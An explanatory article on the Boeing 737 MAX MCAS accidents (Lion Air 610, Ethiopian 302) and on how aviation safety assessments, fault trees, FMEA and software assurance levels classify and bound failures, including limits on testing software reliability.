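# Safety assessment of highly automated systems and the lessons of the Boeing 737 MAX

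## What is MCAS, and what happened on the two flights?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, a single-aisle airliner. US authorities approved the first 737 in 1967 and the first MAX model in March 2017. Two aircraft of that MAX model then crashed within minutes of takeoff, less than five months apart. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a reading that was far too high.

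Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show the regulator that system failures are either harmless enough or rare enough to be acceptable. Boeing made that case for MCAS, and the regulator accepted it. Understanding where the case went wrong requires knowing what MCAS did and what the pilots faced.

### Vanes, tail and trim

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack (AOA). A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures AOA with a vane on each side of the nose that swings into line with the passing air.

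Each vane feeds two computers, as the Indonesian investigation committee KNKT explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash. One detects when a stall is near and sets off the stick shaker, a motor with an off-center weight that rattles the pilot's control column. The other uses AOA to help calculate airspeed and altitude, and passes the AOA value to the flight control computers. A faulty vane can therefore set off the stick shaker, cause one pilot's display to show the wrong speed and altitude, and give the flight control computers a false AOA value, all at once.

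Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the rear of the tail. Holding a steady force on the column is tiring, so pilots relieve it by trimming, which means tilting the whole horizontal tail surface, the stabilizer. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (full nose-down) to about 17 (full nose-up). Flight 302 took off at 5.6 units.

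A single electric motor moves the stabilizer in response to thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels or an automatic system. If the motor runs when it should not, a pilot can cut its power by flipping either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. The pilots must then trim by turning a wheel by hand. Under the checklist for this case, the runaway stabilizer procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip the cutout switches and trim by hand.

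### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack and medium speeds.

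US rules require that a pilot pull harder on the column as the aircraft approaches a stall or maneuvers tightly. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained in its 2020 review of the MAX that the column felt lighter than the rules allow in some small parts of the aircraft's range of speeds and angles. Airliners do not normally fly in those conditions, but the MAX could not gain approval without a remedy. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, a software extension of an existing automatic trim function called the speed trim system. At a high angle of attack, MCAS trimmed the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it further.

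Boeing originally designed MCAS for higher speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing expanded it to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall at low speed and raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees, according to KNKT.

MCAS also required a change to an older safeguard. On every 737, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down command to the trim motor. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

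### The original logic

The MAX has two flight control computers, and on any one flight only one of them ran MCAS. It used the vane on its own side and did not compare the reading with the other vane. From there the logic ran as follows:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing) were fully up, and the AOA reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
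2. The computer trimmed the nose down at a high rate for up to about 10 seconds. AOA and speed determined how far the stabilizer moved.
3. If the reading then fell below a reset level, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.
4. If a pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS stopped at once. Five seconds after the pilot let go, it checked the reading again, and if AOA was still high it issued a new nose-down command.

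The fourth step was based on the assumption that the pilot would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim. Each new command moved the stabilizer a further increment from its current position, so anything the pilot left uncorrected accumulated. For example, if the stabilizer starts at 5.5 units, each command subtracts the full 2.5, and the pilot restores only 1 unit each time, the stabilizer moves from 5.5 to 3.0, 4.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the third command takes it to the nose-down limit at zero. The cycle ends when the nose comes down if the AOA is really high, but it continues indefinitely if the vane always reads high.

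### Lion Air 043: the flight that landed

The aircraft that crashed as flight 610 had the same fault the evening before, when a different crew flew it from Denpasar to Jakarta. Over the preceding days the captain's speed and altitude readings had dropped out several times, and an engineer in Denpasar had replaced the left AOA sensor. The replacement was a repaired unit that the repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The error was constant, and the flight recorder contains no sign that the air data computer flagged the sensor as failed.

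The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and ran for the whole flight. The left speed and altitude readings were lower than the right, which triggered the alerts IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE. A third alert, AOA DISAGREE, should have pointed to the cause. Boeing intended it to appear on every MAX when the vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but the delivered software mistakenly tied it to an optional AOA gauge. About a fifth of airlines had chosen the gauge. Lion Air was not one of them, so the alert did not appear.

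Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds and the crew trimmed it back up. After this had happened several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, and the trimming stopped. The captain later moved the switches back to normal, but the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain turned the motor off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists, including the runaway stabilizer procedure, and flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that KNKT called the decision to continue with the stick shaker running "highly unusual".

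After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its artificial feel. In KNKT's account, the log entry mentions neither the stick shaker nor the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the left air pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, and ran tests, which the systems passed. They released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning with the faulty sensor still installed.

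### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 a.m. with the same 21-degree difference between its vanes. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the ground, and the speed and altitude alerts followed. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar showed and soon afterward reported a "flight control problem".

About two minutes into the flight, the flaps reached the fully up position and MCAS ran for about 10 seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to be extended again. They were at least partly extended for most of the next two and a half minutes. Then they went back up, and MCAS started again as they reached the up position. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of why the flaps were retracted.

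Over about the next six minutes, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain countered nearly every command with several seconds of nose-up trim, and for most of that time he brought the stabilizer back above 5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and read it aloud while answering repeated heading instructions from the controllers. The captain sent for an engineer who was traveling on board.

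A little over a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter than the captain's, and the stabilizer moved steadily toward its limit. The table follows KNKT's reading of the flight recorder.

| Seconds before recording ended | MCAS command | Stabilizer afterward | First officer's pull on the column | First officer's nose-up trim in reply |
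|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units (from 5.4) | not given | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 5 seconds in all |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

For comparison, the certification rules allow a pull of 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds for longer periods. The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. It was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when MCAS issued its last command, a second before the recording stopped. The stabilizer had moved with the commands throughout, which means neither pilot had used the cutout switches.

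### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure if they encountered the same symptoms. Ethiopian Airlines' records list the directive as incorporated in the flight manual. The aircraft kept flying with the original MCAS software.

On flight 302 both vanes read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right stayed near 15. Investigators disagree about why. The NTSB found that the left vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left its evidence out of their final report. In that report, the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), they list electrical and flight control faults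 from the preceding months and object that a bird strike cannot explain them. They are right about that, but the earlier faults do not rule out a bird strike on the day of the accident. The dispute matters little for MCAS, since the left reading was false in both accounts.

The left stick shaker started, the left speed and altitude readings fell below the right, and a caution light for the anti-ice system came on. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed engaged for 32 seconds, but it was also using the false AOA reading, so it calculated that the aircraft was below its minimum speed and lowered the nose to accelerate. While it was engaged, the crew raised the flaps. The autopilot then disengaged, and four seconds later, with the flaps up, all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met.

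The first MCAS command lasted 9 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units while the captain pulled back with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again. The captain then held the trim switch for 9 seconds, and the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches. "Yes yes do it," the captain answered. The third MCAS command came at the expected time, but the stabilizer did not move.

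The motor was now off, but the stabilizer stood at 2.3 units, far below its takeoff position, and the two pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. Thrust was still near its takeoff setting. The speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's operating limit, and kept rising. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. Air loads on the tail make the trim wheel harder to turn as speed increases, and the FAA later required Boeing to analyze and test those forces.

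After about two and a half minutes of this, the captain said that the pitch was not enough, and then, "Put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches, and two brief nose-up trim inputs confirm that the motor had power again. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS issued its fourth command, which moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped 8 degrees in three and a half seconds. When the recording ended, 23 seconds after that command began, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down at about 500 knots.

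### A correct response to a false input

MCAS worked as specified on all three flights. On flight 610 it stopped while the flaps were extended and resumed when they were retracted. On flight 302 it issued its third command five seconds after the captain's last trim input, as the logic required, although the motor had no power to carry it out. The NTSB traced the activations to the erroneous AOA inputs, which are enough to explain them without a separate software or computer fault. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below catastrophic, and its requirements for MCAS included neither a comparison between the two vanes nor a limit on how often a command could repeat. It added both after the crashes.

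## How does a safety assessment turn a possible failure into a design requirement?

When Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", it also determined how often the event could acceptably happen and how closely its engineers had to study the causes. Section 25.1309 of the US rules for airliners makes this connection by requiring failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to show that a design meets the rule. Boeing worked from the 1988 edition, which used the same numerical targets.

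The work usually runs in this order:

1. Engineers define the system, the functions it performs and its connections to other systems.
2. In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), they list how each function could go wrong. Each resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in it is a failure condition.
3. They give each failure condition one of five severity classes.
4. The class sets the requirements: how rare the failure condition must be, whether a single failure may cause it, and how strictly the company must control the development of any software involved.
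5. Engineers analyze the proposed design from two directions. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts and traces the effects of their failures. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts with the failure condition and works down to its causes.
6. A system safety assessment (SSA) brings together the evidence that the finished design meets its requirements. A further assessment considers the SSAs of all the systems together.

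Consider a hypothetical automatic trim function that lowers the nose when a sensor shows a high angle of attack. It could fail to act when the pilot needs it, or act when nothing is wrong. These are separate failure conditions because their effects differ. A bad sensor, a short circuit or a programming mistake could each produce the same unwanted trim, but engineers don't need to know the cause at this stage. The severity class depends on what happens to the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers can therefore do a functional hazard assessment (FHA) early, while the design is still easy to change.

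### The five severity classes

The table gives the classes as they stand in the 2024 circular.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the pilots | Effect on others on board | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Slightly more work | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation needed) |
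| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Distress or so much work that they may not do their tasks accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it |

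A probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour means one occurrence in 100,000 hours, averaged over all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit for its class would occur about 600 times if it were major and about 6 times if it were hazardous. A catastrophic one would have about a 6 percent chance of occurring at all. That low chance fits the legal definition in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current version of the rule, which requires that a catastrophic failure condition not be expected to occur during the whole life of the fleet.

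The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

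The FAA treats these limits as approximate because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise. It may accept a result up to twice the limit for a major condition, or three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can happen.

The class also determines how much analysis a failure condition receives. For a minor condition, a review of the design and its installation is normally enough. For a major one, engineers can often rely on a qualitative argument or on the good record of a similar system. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually require a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities. According to KNKT, Boeing did not build a specific fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation because it had rated that condition as major.

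### FMEA: from a part to its effects

In an FMEA, engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then work out what each failure would do. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces the method to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems, which NASA later used in refined form on the Apollo program.

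The example row below is for an AOA vane on an aircraft like the original MAX. The effects are those the NTSB described on the accident flights, but the failure rate is invented.

| Part | Failure mode | Possible causes | Effects | Signs for the pilots | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left AOA vane | Reads far too high | Wrong calibration, impact damage, electrical fault | Left stick shaker runs; left speed and altitude read low; with flaps up and autopilot off, MCAS trims the nose down | Stick shaker, IAS DISAGREE, ALT DISAGREE, moving trim wheel, heavier column | 10⁻⁵ (assumed) |

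None of the signs in this row identifies the vane. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified the single-point failures in the MCAS design, which are faults that can each cause the unwanted effect on their own.

An FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it does not show what happens when two parts fail together. Modern electronics contain too many components for engineers to examine each one, so they often treat a whole unit as a block and list the ways its function could fail. They usually cover only the most common failure modes and can miss an obscure one. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting the fault it is meant to catch.

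### Fault trees: from an event to its causes

Fault trees deal with combinations of failures. Bell Laboratories developed them in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, to find out which failures could together cause an accidental launch. Boeing and other companies extended the analysis to the whole Minuteman II system.

The original Bell study uses the example of a hot water tank that bursts if its relief valve fails to open and its burner fails to shut off. The tree joins these two failures with an AND gate because both must happen. The burner can stay on because the temperature device fails, the controller fails, or the gas valve does not close. The tree joins these three causes with an OR gate because any one of them is enough.

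A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. The tank has three, each pairing a failure of the relief valve with one of the three burner faults. The valve's failure appears in all of them, so engineers may want to improve the valve first.

If the failure rates are known, the tree also gives a probability for the top event:

- For a part that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of failure in a flight of T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). When the result is small, this is very close to λ × T.
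- At an OR gate, small probabilities add up: P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B).
- At an AND gate, probabilities multiply: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), provided that the two failures are independent.

If failure A makes failure B more likely, the AND gate must multiply the probability of A by the probability of B given that A has happened. This conditional probability may be thousands of times higher than the ordinary probability of B.

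The rates also rest on the assumptions that parts are in the middle of their lives, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and that airlines maintain them as specified. They may therefore poorly reflect repair-shop mistakes, such as the miscalibration of the vane on the Lion Air aircraft.

Thomas, who advocates the rival method STPA, adds that a fault tree mainly records what its authors already know. The method does not guarantee that they have thought of every cause. Thomas cites a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that included a missing alert and an alert that the air traffic controller dismissed as false, but omitted an alert that the controller did not notice. A missing branch adds nothing to the calculated probability of failure, so the calculation does not reveal the gap and makes the design look safer than it is.

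### A worked example: one sensor or two?

The invented trim function shows how a severity class affects the hardware. The whole example is illustrative, including the assumed rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour at which each sensor starts to read falsely high. The top event is unwanted nose-down trim during a one-hour flight. To keep the fault tree small, the example assumes that only the sensors can cause this event, that they work correctly at takeoff, and that the function acts on every false reading that reaches it.

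With one sensor, the tree has a single branch and the result is 10⁻⁵ per hour. That meets the target for a major failure condition but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one. Even a far more reliable sensor would not be acceptable for a catastrophic condition, because a single failure would still cause the event.

Now add a second sensor and a comparison that switches the function off when the two disagree. Unwanted trim requires both sensors to read high on the same flight, by similar amounts. Even if every double failure passes the comparison, the AND gate gives:

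10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is a tenth of the target for catastrophic failures. The result rises with flight length, because a longer flight leaves more time for the second failure. In general, it is λ² × T per hour for a flight of T hours, so a 2.5-hour flight gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

With a second sensor, the function is also lost more often, because a false reading from either sensor now switches it off. This happens about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Loss of the function is the other failure condition from the FHA, and this rate is just acceptable if that condition is classified as major.

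The result of 10⁻¹⁰ holds only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 percent of each sensor's failures also affect the other, perhaps because the same workshop calibrated both wrongly. This is a common-cause failure, and it gives the tree a second branch:

- **Unwanted nose-down trim** (OR gate): about 10⁻⁷ per hour
  - **Both sensors fail separately** (AND gate): about 10⁻¹⁰
    - Left sensor reads high: about 10⁻⁵
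    - Right sensor reads high: about 10⁻⁵
  - **One shared cause makes both read high**: 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The shared cause now accounts for 99.9 percent of the risk. The design still meets the hazardous target but misses the catastrophic one by a factor of 100. It would meet the catastrophic target only if no more than about one sensor failure in 11,000 affected both sensors. A third sensor would not help if the same cause could affect all three.

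The design would also break the rule against single failures. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so the failures of two sensors with a shared weakness can count as one. Manufacturers have separate methods for finding shared causes, since the fault tree includes only those that the engineers already know about.

### Failures that nobody notices

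The comparison between the sensors can also fail. Suppose it stops working without warning and the function uses only the left sensor. Nothing seems wrong until that sensor reads high and the function acts. This is a latent failure, and because it can last for many flights, the chance that it is present grows with the time since the last check.

Assume that the comparison fails in this way once in a million hours and that mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the probability that it has already failed is 10⁻⁶ × 1,000, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the sensor's failure rate gives:

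1/1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten times the catastrophic limit. Testing every 100 hours would bring it down to 10⁻⁹.

The FAA's 2024 circular includes the same trade-off. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other failure can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour, because 1/1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the other failure has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent failure can have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The FAA added explicit limits on such pairs of failures to its rules in 2024. Under the circular, manufacturers should first try to remove latent failures by adding monitors and warnings. Where they cannot, automatic or pilot-initiated tests are better than maintenance checks at long intervals.

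The missing AOA DISAGREE alert on most MAX aircraft had a similar effect, because a warning was absent and no one was told. But this kind of calculation assumes that a part works at first, so it would not have covered an alert that was missing from the first flight.

### What the methods do well

Engineers use FMEA to consider what happens when each part fails, and fault trees to look for combinations of failures they might otherwise miss. Together, the two methods show where an extra sensor would improve safety and where it would achieve little, for example because the sensors could all fail from a shared cause. The written analysis also traces each requirement back to the effect that justifies it, so a regulator can question any step.

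The FAA has kept the Concorde-era targets because, in its judgment, the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. The agency is judging its own approach, and the circular gives no accident figures to support its conclusion. That safety also depends on more than the calculations. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. They combine backup systems, physical separation, warnings, crew procedures and safety margins, then use the calculations to check the result. The safety record is therefore good evidence for the practice as a whole, but weaker evidence that any particular probability is correct.

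### Where the pilots come in

A fault tree includes probabilities for sensor and valve failures, but usually not for pilot errors. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. According to Thomas, Boeing used simulators in 1968 to estimate pilot errors for a fault tree, but found human behavior far too complex to assess accurately.

Engineers usually account for pilots earlier in the assessment, when they classify the severity of a failure condition. They may take into account that the crew will notice the failure and limit its effects. If the signs are recognizable and the necessary actions do not overload the crew, engineers can treat the correct response as certain.

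For the invented trim function, this one judgment decides how many sensors the aircraft needs:

| Judgment about the pilots | Class | Allowed probability per hour | Design that meets it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| They notice the trim and counter it, with significantly more work | Major | About 10⁻⁵ | One sensor |
| They are so overloaded that they may not do their tasks correctly | Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | Two compared sensors, with up to 1 percent of failures shared |
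| They may lose control of the aircraft | Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | Two compared sensors that fail independently |

The sensors and the unwanted trim are the same in every row, but changing only the expected response changes the allowed probability by a factor of up to 10,000.

Rating a failure "major" can mean relying on the pilots to counter it almost every time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the unwanted trim causes a crash whenever the pilots fail to counter it. With one sensor, the function acts wrongly 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Keeping crashes from this cause to 10⁻⁹ per hour would then require the pilots to fail at most once in 10,000 such events. The FAA does not require this calculation, so a manufacturer can depend on such a success rate without writing it down.

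The 2024 circular partly guards against this. It says manufacturers should not substitute crew action for sound design and should consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all.

The NTSB found that Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS assumed that pilots would respond in time. Under that rating, Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition did not apply to a major hazard, so it did not prevent Boeing from relying on one angle-of-attack vane.

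## How do these methods treat software that controls an aircraft?

The fault tree for the invented trim function included a failure rate for each sensor but left out the program that acts on the readings. A real assessment has to cover the program too, because a programming mistake could move the stabilizer just as a faulty vane could. But engineers have no comparable failure rate for the program.

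### Errors that wait for the right input

Angle-of-attack vanes break, corrode and drift out of calibration, and across a large fleet they do so at a fairly steady rate. Software does not wear out, so any fault in a program is present from the first day, in every copy, and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure means that a part no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake by a person, for example in a requirement or in the code, and it may cause a failure but does not count as one.

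The inputs, however, do vary from flight to flight. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this fact to describe software errors with probabilities. Suppose a program has a probability p of giving a wrong answer to any one input, and receives K inputs per hour. Over t hours, the probability of at least one error is:

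1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or about K × t × p when the result is small

A flight control program that handles 10 inputs per second receives 360,000 of them in a 10-hour flight. For the probability of an error on that flight to stay at 10⁻⁹, the probability of an error on each input, p, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This probability depends on the conditions the program runs in as much as on the program itself. With the flaps up, the autopilot off and an angle-of-attack vane reading far too high, the original MCAS would trim the nose down every time, so unwanted trim was rare only because such readings were rare.

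Thomas goes further and argues that a probability for a software mistake only expresses ignorance, because engineers should fix any mistake they know about. He adds that many fault trees omit software or give it a single box labeled "software failure", which doesn't help the programmers. His criticism of the box is fair, but a regulator still has to decide whether the effects of undiscovered mistakes are rare enough.

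### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Engineers can estimate a program's error rate by running it for a long time and counting the errors. If it runs for N hours without one, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. The table applies this bound to the targets for the three most serious severity classes.

| Target per hour | Error-free hours needed | Time on one test rig | Time on 1,000 rigs |
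|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

An error that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to appear on average. Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ for a whole 10-hour flight. At that rate, ten units tested at the same time would also take about 114,000 years to produce one failure on average, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

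Engineers can also extrapolate from how errors become rarer as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of an error per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running time. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

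Computing is far cheaper now, and a company can run many simulated copies of a program at once, so the number of hours is less of an obstacle. But the simulated flights must still resemble real ones. MCAS could have run for billions of hours without failing in a simulation that never included a badly wrong vane reading. Someone must also decide whether each of the program's answers is correct. If the standard is the written requirement, MCAS would have passed even with a false reading.

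Some researchers are more hopeful about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves make an exception for slow systems, calculating that a program with one input per day, which testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Testing may be able to show that software meets the target for a major failure condition, but not the catastrophic target.

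### Why a second program is not like a second sensor

A second sensor protects against random failures of the first, but a second copy of a program does not protect against a programming mistake, because both copies make the same error on the same input. In N-version programming, separate teams instead each write a program from the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs.

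The combined system is much more reliable if the programs err independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that each err once in a million runs. With independent errors, two of the three would be wrong together about 3 times in 10¹² runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour, a million times higher.

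*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial inputs. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable, averaging about 7 errors per 10,000 inputs, but several failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. The researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

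These were student programs, much less reliable than flight software has to be. But a similar experiment on very reliable programs could not show whether they err independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each err at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and err together at 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no shared error. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

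Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial inputs. At least two programs then failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs wrongly used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the AI system or the programming language did not remove the shared errors.

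Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because most of their members shared a mistake.

The 737 already has some diversity of this kind. According to Satcom Guru's *Failure is an Option* (2018), a post on an avionics blog, each of the two flight control computers contains two different processors, programmed by different people. This offers some protection against a coding mistake, but not against a mistake in the specification that both teams follow.

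### Development assurance

Since engineers cannot measure the required error rate, aviation regulators accept evidence about how a company developed the software. This approach, called development assurance, uses planned checks to give adequate confidence that the errors in requirements, design and code have been found and corrected. The FAA accepts it for systems too complex to test in every possible state.

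The industry standard ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, including where the requirements come from. A second standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers the software written to meet those requirements. The functional hazard assessment (FHA) links the two, because the severity class of a function's failure conditions determines that function's development assurance level. The table lists the levels from least to most demanding, and each level includes the checks from the rows above it.

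| Level | Severity class | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Tests cover the high-level requirements |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Engineers review detailed design and code; tests run every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Tests make every decision come out both true and false |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |

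Software whose failure has no safety effect is level E and has no objectives to meet.

Levels C to A add requirements on how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For example, a simplified rule might trim the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the AOA reading is high. At level C, one test with all three conditions true is enough, because it runs the trim statement. Level B also needs a test in which the rule does not trigger. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and three in which a different condition is false each time while the other two stay true.

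Software with the original MCAS logic could pass all four tests. In each test, the engineer supplies an AOA reading and checks that the software issues the right command, but does not check whether the reading is true. DO-178C also calls for tests with abnormal inputs, but a reading with a constant 21-degree error can look valid.

When a test fails, according to an engineer quoted by Microsoft, the team goes back to the requirement and works out whether the code or the test was wrong. A passed test prompts no such review, so a mistaken requirement can remain in place as long as the code follows it.

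Finding mistaken requirements is mainly a task for ARP4754, which distinguishes verification, showing that the system meets its requirements, from validation, showing that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. At levels A and B, people who didn't write the requirements should validate them. At level C, the people who wrote them may do so, and at level D, the company agrees with the regulator how much validation to do.

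### What changes when the severity class is wrong

Software is assigned level C if its failure condition is rated "major". If the failure condition is really catastrophic, the software should have been level A. Level C has 62 DO-178C objectives, compared with 71 for level A, but only 5 need an independent check, compared with 30. The requirements may also go without independent validation.

The rating can also affect the hardware. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that a "hazardous" rating would have led Boeing to use the two processors already inside each flight control computer, one to give commands and the other to monitor them. That would have guarded against a processor fault, but if both processors had used the same faulty angle-of-attack vane, they would have produced the same wrong command.

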